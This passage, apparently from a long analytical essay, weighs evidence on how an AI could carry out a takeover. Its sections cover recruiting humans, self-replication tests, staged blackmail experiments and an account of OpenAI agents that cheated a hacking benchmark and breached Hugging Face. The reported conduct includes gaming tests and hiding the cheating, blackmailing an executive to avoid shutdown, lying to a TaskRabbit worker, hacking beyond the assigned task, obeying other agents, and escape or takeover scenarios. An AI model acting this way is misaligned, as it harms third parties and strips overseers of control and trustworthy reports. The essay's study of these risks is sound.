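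A predicted structure shows a machine part at rest, but a working machine needs parts that grip, move and let go in the right order while water molecules knock them about. The parts also have to fit together in large numbers without sticking to the wrong neighbour, and in Yudkowsky's plan the machines have to follow instructions and build something better than themselves. AlphaFold was trained overwhelmingly on natural proteins, so it is less reliable for machines unlike anything in nature. Designers can stick to proteins whose shapes are easy to predict, but laboratories still usually make and test many designs to find a few that work well.

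Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess in the supplement is that an AI could solve nanotechnology mostly by thinking, with a fairly short testing phase. Yet they write of Freitas's design for an artificial blood cell that a first idea for something so new and complex is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". They argue that this hardly matters in the long run, because inventors can fail a thousand times and need to succeed only once, as they did with aircraft. That is a good reason to think that a superintelligence would eventually succeed, but it counts against the one-week timetable, which leaves no room for even three or four failures.

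### Proofs and experiments in 2026

AI's recent record differs greatly depending on whether a computer can check the answer. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis weeks before. The proof of the main result about four-dimensional spaces is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. An AI that works this way can try an idea, find the mistake and try again without waiting for anything outside the computer.

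Biology has been slower. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Working out what the system does was taking much longer, and CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that its function was still unknown in early October. CNN also quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

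Medicine is slower still. Also in September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in its final-stage trial. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted such a gap in 2025, with mathematics and computer science speeding up far more than drug development. The evidence supports Kelly's claim that more intelligence shortens some kinds of work much more than others, but we can't infer from it how long a takeover would take. Drug trials are slow partly because the law requires proof that the drug is safe, and partly because doctors have to check on patients months later. An AI building a machine for its own use wouldn't need anyone's approval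 and might not care about side effects.

These systems are also much weaker than the one in the scenario. A superintelligence might have guessed what the enzymes do from the same databases, just as Einstein got more out of Mercury's orbit than other physicists did. What Claude left unexplained doesn't rule this out. But the mathematical results don't show that a stronger AI could do without experiments, because mathematics requires no new data about the world.

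Researchers can learn more by testing AIs in artificial worlds with unfamiliar laws. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), introduces tests in which AIs run experiments inside a simulator and try to work out its hidden rules. Because each experiment is just a computation, ARIA can test reasoning skill without the delays of a real laboratory. In early runs, ARIA found that agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts when they could, instead of working out the rules themselves.

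### Shortening the wait

Better simulation would help most where it can replace the early rounds of testing. Researchers looking for new materials already use rough calculations to discard most of the candidates and slower ones to discard most of the rest, then test the few that remain in the laboratory. Even inexact calculations are good enough for this if they are right often enough that some good candidates survive.

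Parallel experiments save time when the researcher knows in advance what to ask. Suppose a design has failed and there are a million possible causes. Twenty yes-or-no tests are enough to find the right one if each test halves the possibilities. If each test takes a week, running them one after another takes 20 weeks, but a researcher who can plan all 20 at the start can run them together in one week. Extra intelligence is most valuable here, because planning the tests well takes thought and little else. But extra intelligence doesn't help with steps that depend on each other. In the 2008 plan, each generation of machines builds the next, so an AI can't test the second generation before the first one exists.

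Better methods can also arrive partway through a project. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and finished two years early. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using improved equipment. An AI that noticed such equipment bottlenecks sooner could save more time, though even with the improvements the human project took over a decade.

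Robots can already run some experiments without a break. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixed and heated powders for 17 days and made 41 of 58 target materials. Other chemists disputed whether any of the materials were new, partly because they thought the automated analysis had misread the results. In February 2026, OpenAI described connecting its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to make protein production cheaper. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, but in only six rounds, because the model needed the results of each round before it could choose the next mixtures.

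Laboratory robots remove the delays caused by people sleeping, making mistakes and doing one thing at a time, but they don't make powders react or cells grow any faster. The robots also belong to companies and universities, so an AI without its own laboratory would first have to rent one, break into one or find somebody to do the work.

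## People who do physical work for an AI: experiments and recorded cases

The AI's fourth step would be to find people to do the work. No recorded case involves an AI recruiting people for a takeover, so the evidence comes from tests, staged experiments and websites where software can already hire people for small jobs.

The scenarios use four kinds of human intermediary.

| Kind | What the scenarios ask of the person | How many people | What could expose the plan |
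|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | To do a task for a false reason | One in Yudkowsky's 2008 plan, a large workforce for Sable | A question that the AI answers badly, or a result that does not fit the story |
| Paid | To do a job without asking what it is for | From one to many thousands | Payment records, or a worker who gets curious about the employer |
| Coerced | To obey under threat | A few while the AI is hiding, many more once it rules openly | A victim who goes to the police |
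| Accomplice | To own property, sign documents or recruit others, knowing that an AI is in charge | Perhaps one, for Karnofsky's secret headquarters | A change of heart, or a boast to a friend |

These kinds of helper overlap. The helper in Yudkowsky's 2022 version may take a bribe without knowing who is offering it, and so is both paid and deceived. Secrecy depends mostly on how much the helper knows. An accomplice knows enough to stop the plan by reporting it. A deceived worker doesn't know the plan and so can't reveal it, though investigators might learn something from the job itself.

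### Deception, from one lie to several invented people

In the best-known case, from 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4, then unreleased, could gather resources and copy itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, the model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

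GPT-4 had a lot of help. A tester directed it to TaskRabbit and operated the browser, which the model could not do, and the testers concluded that it was ineffective at gathering resources on its own. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to those representations, but GPT-4 wrote out a plan to lie and then lied, which is about the clearest evidence of deception that written reasoning can provide.

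By 2026, AI agents could use a browser without a person operating it for them. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, which needed approval from one of the project's maintainers. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*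 also reported.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not finish the exercise within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI could not yet determine how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. This matters for judging the agent's motives, though the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

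The attempt failed against someone whose job includes rejecting bad code. A person hired to collect a parcel has less reason to be suspicious and less to check. AISI thought that even with the people the agents targeted, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

### Hiring people online

An AI with money may be able to hire people to do physical work without telling them an elaborate lie. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that agents could commit physical crimes through people they hire on freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. RentAHuman, a site built for AI agents to hire people, launched in February 2026. It lets software post a task, choose among the applicants and release the payment after receiving proof of the work. Tasks have included taking photographs, attending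 meetings and tasting food.

The site attracted workers quickly. Its founder claimed 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile published by the start-up programme Y Combinator. By December 2026, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. It gave no figure for completed tasks, but the available evidence suggests there have been far fewer tasks completed than profiles advertised.

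For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The listings had places for 12,049 workers, while the site reported 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for every place. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25. Only 37 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no places filled.

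Some would-be workers have described the same shortage. One of the researchers applied for a trivial job, did it, sent in proof and never heard back. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's two-day search for work on the site, which earned him nothing.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, and a bot can use the ordinary website, so the number of AI employers could be higher or lower. One account with the name of a coding assistant posted pieces of a larger job, and another apparent agent requested an urgent delivery, but the researchers could not rule out that a human was behind either. heise online's *Rent a human* noted that people write some of the requests, and that some are nonsense probably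 meant to add to the excitement about AI agents.

A later count found less activity by agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The requesters had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that offered a real task, 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, from only 20 account names. Two competing sites were almost empty.

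There is little sign yet of AIs employing people on a large scale. But for the takeover scenarios, the number of willing workers matters more than the number of jobs, and workers are plentiful and cheap. A thousand errands at the median price would cost $25,000. The workers also can't tell whom they are working for. In the February data, the site labeled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels.

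### Blackmail in staged settings

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

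| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail somebody in ordinary use. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options and put the damaging secret in a small inbox, where the model could hardly miss it. The company knew of no such blackmail in real use. The models may also have suspected a test. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was not. The model seems to have behaved better when it suspected a test, so a staged test could understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

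The models used the threat to stop someone from doing something, which takes a single decision. Yudkowsky's blackmailed helper has to carry out unfamiliar work correctly, and a frightened person who wants to sabotage the job can do it badly and claim it was an accident. A blackmailed worker also knows from the first message that something is wrong, which a deceived worker may never learn, and has a strong motive to get help. An AI in hiding would therefore probably use threats sparingly, on people who have something to lose by going to the police.

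### How well AI persuades people

An AI that can't pay or threaten a person might still persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than random online workers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI still did better after the debaters had practised against it.

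The last experiment is closer to what a takeover would need because it asked people to give something up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

AI seems to have won by writing more. It sent about 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI recruiting people by text would have this advantage, but it might lose much of it on the telephone, where it would have to speak slowly enough for people to follow. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart.

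When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This fading hardly matters for an errand that takes an afternoon, but somebody who has to keep a secret for two years would need persuading repeatedly. An AI could do that, but it would leave more messages for others to find.

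Persuasion is much weaker when the AI has to hide it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a vote, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

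One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. Four in ten targeted users never got the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did get it changed their minds only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users of the altered chatbot also rated it more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

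Judging by these results, an AI would probably struggle to win over a whole population in secret. It wouldn't need to change the views of hired helpers, since a courier needs only an address and a fee, whatever they think about basic income. Accomplices would be harder to recruit because the AI would at some point have to ask them outright.

### People who might help knowingly

The evidence for strong loyalty to AI systems comes from scattered cases. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He went public, said he had found it a lawyer at its request, and lost his job. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with a newer one. Some users said they had lost a friend, and so many protested that the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

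In 2023 a British court heard the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. The plan was his own and served no goal of the chatbot's, but the chatbot encouraged him when he told it about the plan.

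None of these people was working for an AI that was seeking power, and the first two cases involved open and lawful protest. But the cases show that some people will make serious sacrifices over an AI system, even one that is far less capable than a superintelligence and isn't trying to recruit anyone. Lemoine's case also suggests that expertise and inside access don't prevent this. An accomplice doesn't have to be devoted to the AI, either. The Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés for their own reasons, and an accomplice might simply expect to get rich.

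The persuasion experiments measure average effects, which are a poor guide here because an AI would need only a few unusual people. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If one in a million would knowingly help an AI take power, 300 million users would include 300 accomplices.

The AI would still have to find them. Suppose it could judge from conversations who would help, and was wrong about only one in a thousand of the people who wouldn't. It would pick out nearly all of the 300, along with about 300,000 people who might report it. It could shorten the list by asking for harmless favours first and a little more each time, but this would take longer, and the company running the chatbot might read the conversations.

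### Identity checks and screening

Banks, employers and websites often ask people to prove who they are, and these checks stop some AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that during the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private data. Some got approval for some of the data. Others got no reply, or the site rejected them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

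Identity checks on hiring sites mostly apply to workers, whereas an AI hiring people would be the employer. YeckehZaare found that 31 percent of the task listings asked workers for proof of identity, while the labels describing employers came from the employers themselves or from the platform. Requiring employers to prove that a person is responsible for each job would make anonymous hiring harder. An accomplice who lent a name and a bank account could get around much of this requirement, so the value of identity checks depends partly on how rare accomplices are.

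Sites and suppliers can also examine the request itself. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive listings, such as those seeking fraudulent accounts. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 by hand. The rules would also catch mainly careless employers, because an AI that understood the rules could describe its errands innocently. Suppliers of dangerous materials are in a better position because they can judge an order by its contents, whatever reason the customer gives.

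### Unreliable helpers

People hired for small jobs can turn up late, misread instructions or take the money without doing the work. An AI can't supervise them in person, which may be why so many listings ask for evidence. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 percent wanted photographs and 27 percent wanted video. Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75 percent called for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of those with a human label. But the agent and bot listings came from only 20 account names, so the difference may be due to chance.

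Suppose that a plan needs 20 errands and that each helper does the job properly 70 percent of the time. The chance that all 20 go right is

0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008

or about 1 in 1,250. If the AI gives each errand to three people and needs only one of them to succeed, the chance for each errand rises to 97.3 percent and the chance for the whole plan to about 58 percent. With five people on each errand it is about 95 percent. This assumes that the helpers fail independently and that the AI can tell whose work is good. A photograph can prove that somebody delivered a box, but it is much less use for proving that somebody mixed a solution correctly.

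An AI with enough money could therefore solve the problem of unreliable workers by hiring 100 people instead of 20.

### From one errand to a long secret project

If each of n helpers has a probability p of exposing the AI's plan, the chance that it stays secret is

(1 − p)^n

If each helper has a 1 percent chance (p) of giving the plan away, the chance that it stays secret is 99 percent with one helper, 37 percent with a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand. A workforce the size of Sable's would almost certainly give the plan away unless p is tiny.

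The usual reply is that the AI can keep p, the chance that any one helper exposes the secret, tiny by splitting the work so that nobody sees the whole. If p is 1 in 100,000, there is a 99 percent chance that a thousand helpers will keep the secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at once, and most of them learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima. But the Soviet Union learned much earlier, from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had to understand the bomb to do his job.

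An AI might avoid having a leaker like Klaus Fuchs, since it could do the physics itself and give people only the manual work. AI agents have already shown some skill at organising work among themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments and appointed other agents as recruiters. The recruiters persuaded more agents to run experiments that were likely to ruin those agents' own tasks.

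An AI's human workers would be harder to manage than those on the Manhattan Project, who knew the war was the reason for the secrecy and had guards and censors enforcing it. The AI's workers would be free to talk about a strange job, post pictures of it or ask other people what it could be for. The formula also treats each helper separately, but a detective who noticed one odd errand could follow the payments to the other helpers.

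Some work is hard to split into tasks that hide its purpose. A courier doesn't need to know what is in a parcel, but a technician repairing a new kind of machine has to know what it should do, and may well wonder who wants it. The AI could diagnose the fault and direct the technician through a camera and an earpiece, as Cotra imagines for workers under an established AI government, but the technician would still see the machine and might wonder what it is for.

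## Computers and access taken without permission: tests and incidents

An AI needs money to hire people and computers to run more copies of itself. In the third link of the chain, it acquires both. Researchers have tested how much of this work AI agents can do when instructed to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did some of it without being told to.

Copying an AI means copying its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and the software that runs the model. The copy then needs a powerful computer to run on, and it can keep using that computer only if it pays for it or the owner doesn't notice.

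### Four abilities, tested separately

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running outside human control. The tasks include opening a cloud computing account, sending a cryptocurrency payment and setting up copies that can make further copies.

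AISI tested seven models. The best one scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but on this measure a model succeeds if any one of ten attempts works. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10

which reaches 50 percent when p is only about 7 percent. On a single task, then, a model could get that score while failing more than nine times out of ten. An AI on the real internet could also try again, but each failure might alert somebody.

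The models were good at renting suitable computers, and they talked some simulated people into giving them money. None produced fake identity documents good enough to fool a simple check, though AISI expected better image generators to change that soon. A few models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, so the scores may understate what they could do.

The banks and cloud companies in these tests were mostly simulations, and no model had to carry out all the steps in sequence. A model that passed every step might therefore still be unable to replicate on its own, though failure at a necessary step is good evidence that it can't. Scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent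 of the time. Those two models were still better at getting money and computers than at installing copies and keeping them running.

### From one machine to the next

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested the middle steps of the process together. They told an agent to break into a second computer and install a working AI there. Three of the four models with public weights copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so those models had to install a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model, instead.

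| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

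Both companies have since released stronger models, which would probably do better. In another trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, and then the researchers stopped the experiment.

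If every copy made another every 54 minutes, there would be about a thousand after nine hours. But a population of copies grows only if

attempts per copy × chance of success > 1

before somebody shuts the copy down. At the third step of a longer series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 6 percent of the time, so each copy would need about 17 attempts just to replace itself.

Self-replication would be harder on the real internet. Each target in the experiment had one easily exploited weakness and no further defences, and one critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to "soft jelly". The targets also had expensive data-centre chips, which most computers lack. The agents started on a machine that already held the weights, whereas an AI company's own model would have to take them from a guarded system. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication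 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI spreading by itself.

The agents were following instructions, so the experiment measured ability. There is less evidence about whether an AI would do this unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under pressure and gave them the means. AISI, whose report covers models up to October 2025, had seen no evidence of a model trying it spontaneously. Anthropic and OpenAI have made replication less important in their safety rules, so it no longer triggers Anthropic's stricter protections or holds up an OpenAI release.

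An AI model might also reproduce by training a successor instead of copying its own files. Hintze (2026) tested this in *Self-Replicating Language Models* and found that small models could replicate and evolve, but that a large model could not yet reproduce this way, for both technical and economic reasons. For now, a large model would have to copy its weights to reproduce.

### The message board

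The OpenAI incident began in May 2026, while the company was training a research model that it did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent, meaning one running copy of the model with its own task, worked in an isolated virtual computer. But the agents shared a service for downloading software, and on 12 May one of them used it to leave a note asking others for a missing file. Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) explains that some tasks were impossible without internet access, which OpenAI had forgotten to provide. Two weeks after the note, an agent got onto the internet, and others soon learned how from other agents' messages.

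By 4 July the agents were so active that the service crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, inadvertently erasing the messages. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people in charge of the repair did not understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

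On 7 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a particular program in a particular way and retrieve a hidden code. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) that the test's makers think 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. Training had taught this model to keep going when a task looked hopeless. On 8 July, one stuck agent started a new message board. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

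Within four hours, the agents had found and checked a way to work out the code for any task without doing it. They could have handed in their answers then, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring system to reject cheating. They spent the next five days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk describe how agents tried to swap the programs for easier ones, fool the scoring system and hide the cheating in their own records. Several agents ended their runs early so the others could learn how the scoring worked.

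### Hugging Face, then OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, grew out of these efforts. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. It later worked out how to use the company's servers to get at unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using its method, and about 700 joined the attack in all. They ran programs on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk examined the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked, but some agents were looking for solutions to their own tasks, or for computers and passwords that the group could share.

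Some agents refused, including one that wrote that the others' activities were "clearly unethical". Another recognised that nobody had asked it to attack a real company, and paused. When a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Safety training that works on a single agent may therefore fail in a group if the agents take instructions from one another.

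Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that these agents belonged to a separate test and had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but found keys that the first group had left behind. Their activity set off an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. The company reported no effect on its products or customers' data.

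Much less is known about what these agents were trying to do. The agreement between OpenAI and the outside investigators covered the attack on Hugging Face, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July.

### What the agents did and did not seek

The agents did much of what the third link requires. They got onto the internet, took over computers, collected passwords and organised themselves to do well on a test. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group later. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale.

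The agents may also have acted out of habit. OpenAI found that complex cheating and forbidden communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Agents that had learned to look for hidden files and talk to each other would do so again in July, whether or not they had worked out that resources help with most goals. To prevent such behavior, developers can stop rewarding a bad habit, but an agent that reasons its way to taking resources might do it in situations that no training covered.

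The agents showed little sign of wanting lasting power. Those that ended their runs early acted against self-preservation, although Bostrom had allowed that software with many copies might not care about any one of them. OpenAI mentions no agent copying its weights to an outside computer in its summary, and none of the machines the agents took over could build or move anything.

The agents also did not need to keep a copy of themselves running, the ability that was hardest for models in AISI's tests, because OpenAI was supplying the computers and had not realised what the agents were doing with them. Once it did, it could stop the tests and lock the weights away. An AI that had escaped to rented or stolen machines would have to survive a search by people who knew it was there.

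### Cotra's warning

In August, Cotra called the incident more than halfway to a takeover, comparing it with earlier cases in which a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. In this incident, over a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted individual agents, and tried to hide what they had done. Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a lasting secret operation inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within about six months.

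From there, she imagines the operation recruiting each new model and weakening the systems that might detect it. The company would hand more and more of its work to these models, and eventually the agents would control its AI development. If governments and armies depended on that AI by then, the agents could seize power. She also fears that a later group would hide better, so there might not be another warning this clear.

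Cotra's "halfway" compares kinds of behaviour, for which nobody has a scale. She also has to explain why agents that wanted a good score would come to want a permanent operation. She points out that the agents could easily have concentrated on fooling people instead of the scoring system, but she, Greenblatt and Wijk found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Agents that are better at pursuing the same narrow goal might simply finish the test sooner. A lasting operation would make more sense if their tasks went on for months, or if training taught them to value the group for its own sake. The sacrifices in July are some reason to worry about the second possibility.

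She also has to take into account that OpenAI had left out protections that it uses in its public products. When it later restored ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in similar tests, the tendency to break into other systems fell, with the largest drop more than 100-fold.

### A failure of security

That result fits the argument of Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that the incidents are primarily a security problem. They say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They therefore think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control (safeguards that limit what agents can do even when they misbehave) than on alignment. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would rather defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and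 military AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan also find support for their view that AI's dangers will appear gradually. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. 80,000 Hours agrees that Hugging Face suffered no major damage, but adds that nobody knows what a similar group of agents would do to a bank or a hospital.

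OpenAI had the methods and did not use them, which is a problem for this view. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. They also do not consider control solved, and their optimism depends on companies and governments investing enough in it. The agents' clumsiness is only weak evidence that later groups will be easy to spot, because these agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring system.

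Tests since July show no sign that the behaviour is going away by itself. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's next major model attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than two earlier ones. AISI ran these simulations with the filters meant to block such attacks switched off, so the result measures what the model attempts without them. Kapoor and Narayanan could take this as a reason to keep the filters on, and Cotra could take it as a sign that the underlying tendency is growing.

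The two sides disagree most about whether people will still notice the next attempt in time. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would have been fast enough in July, but the monitoring would be much less useful against agents that had learned to keep their plans out of their written reasoning, which many safety researchers expect to happen.

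## How fast machines could build more machines: industrial evidence

An AI that had taken over computers and hidden from its makers would still depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. If molecular machines turn out to be impossible or too hard to design, the alternative is an industry of ordinary-sized machines, in which robots run the mines and factories that make more robots. The industry as a whole could copy itself, even though no single robot could. Most of its parts already exist in some form, so we have much better evidence about its growth than about that of diamondoid bacteria.

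### What a self-reproducing machine must contain

People used to argue that a machine could only make things simpler than itself, just as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. Another argument was that a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

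The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around both problems in the 1940s. He imagined a machine with an arm and a tape of instructions, surrounded by spare parts. The machine picks out the parts it needs and joins them as the tape directs until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine first follows the instructions and then copies them without interpreting them. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

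*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists the abilities that von Neumann thought a self-replicating machine must have. It must work as a general-purpose computer, so that it can follow complicated instructions. It must be able to handle the kinds of matter and energy it consists of. It must also be able to build any machine that its stock of parts allows, including a copy of itself if the parts are sufficient. Von Neumann proved that a simplified version, a pattern on a grid of squares, had all these abilities.

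The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but not that it is easy, because the sea supplies finished parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that somebody else has otherwise completed. A self-replicating machine is therefore more impressive the less it gets from outside.

### NASA's lunar factory

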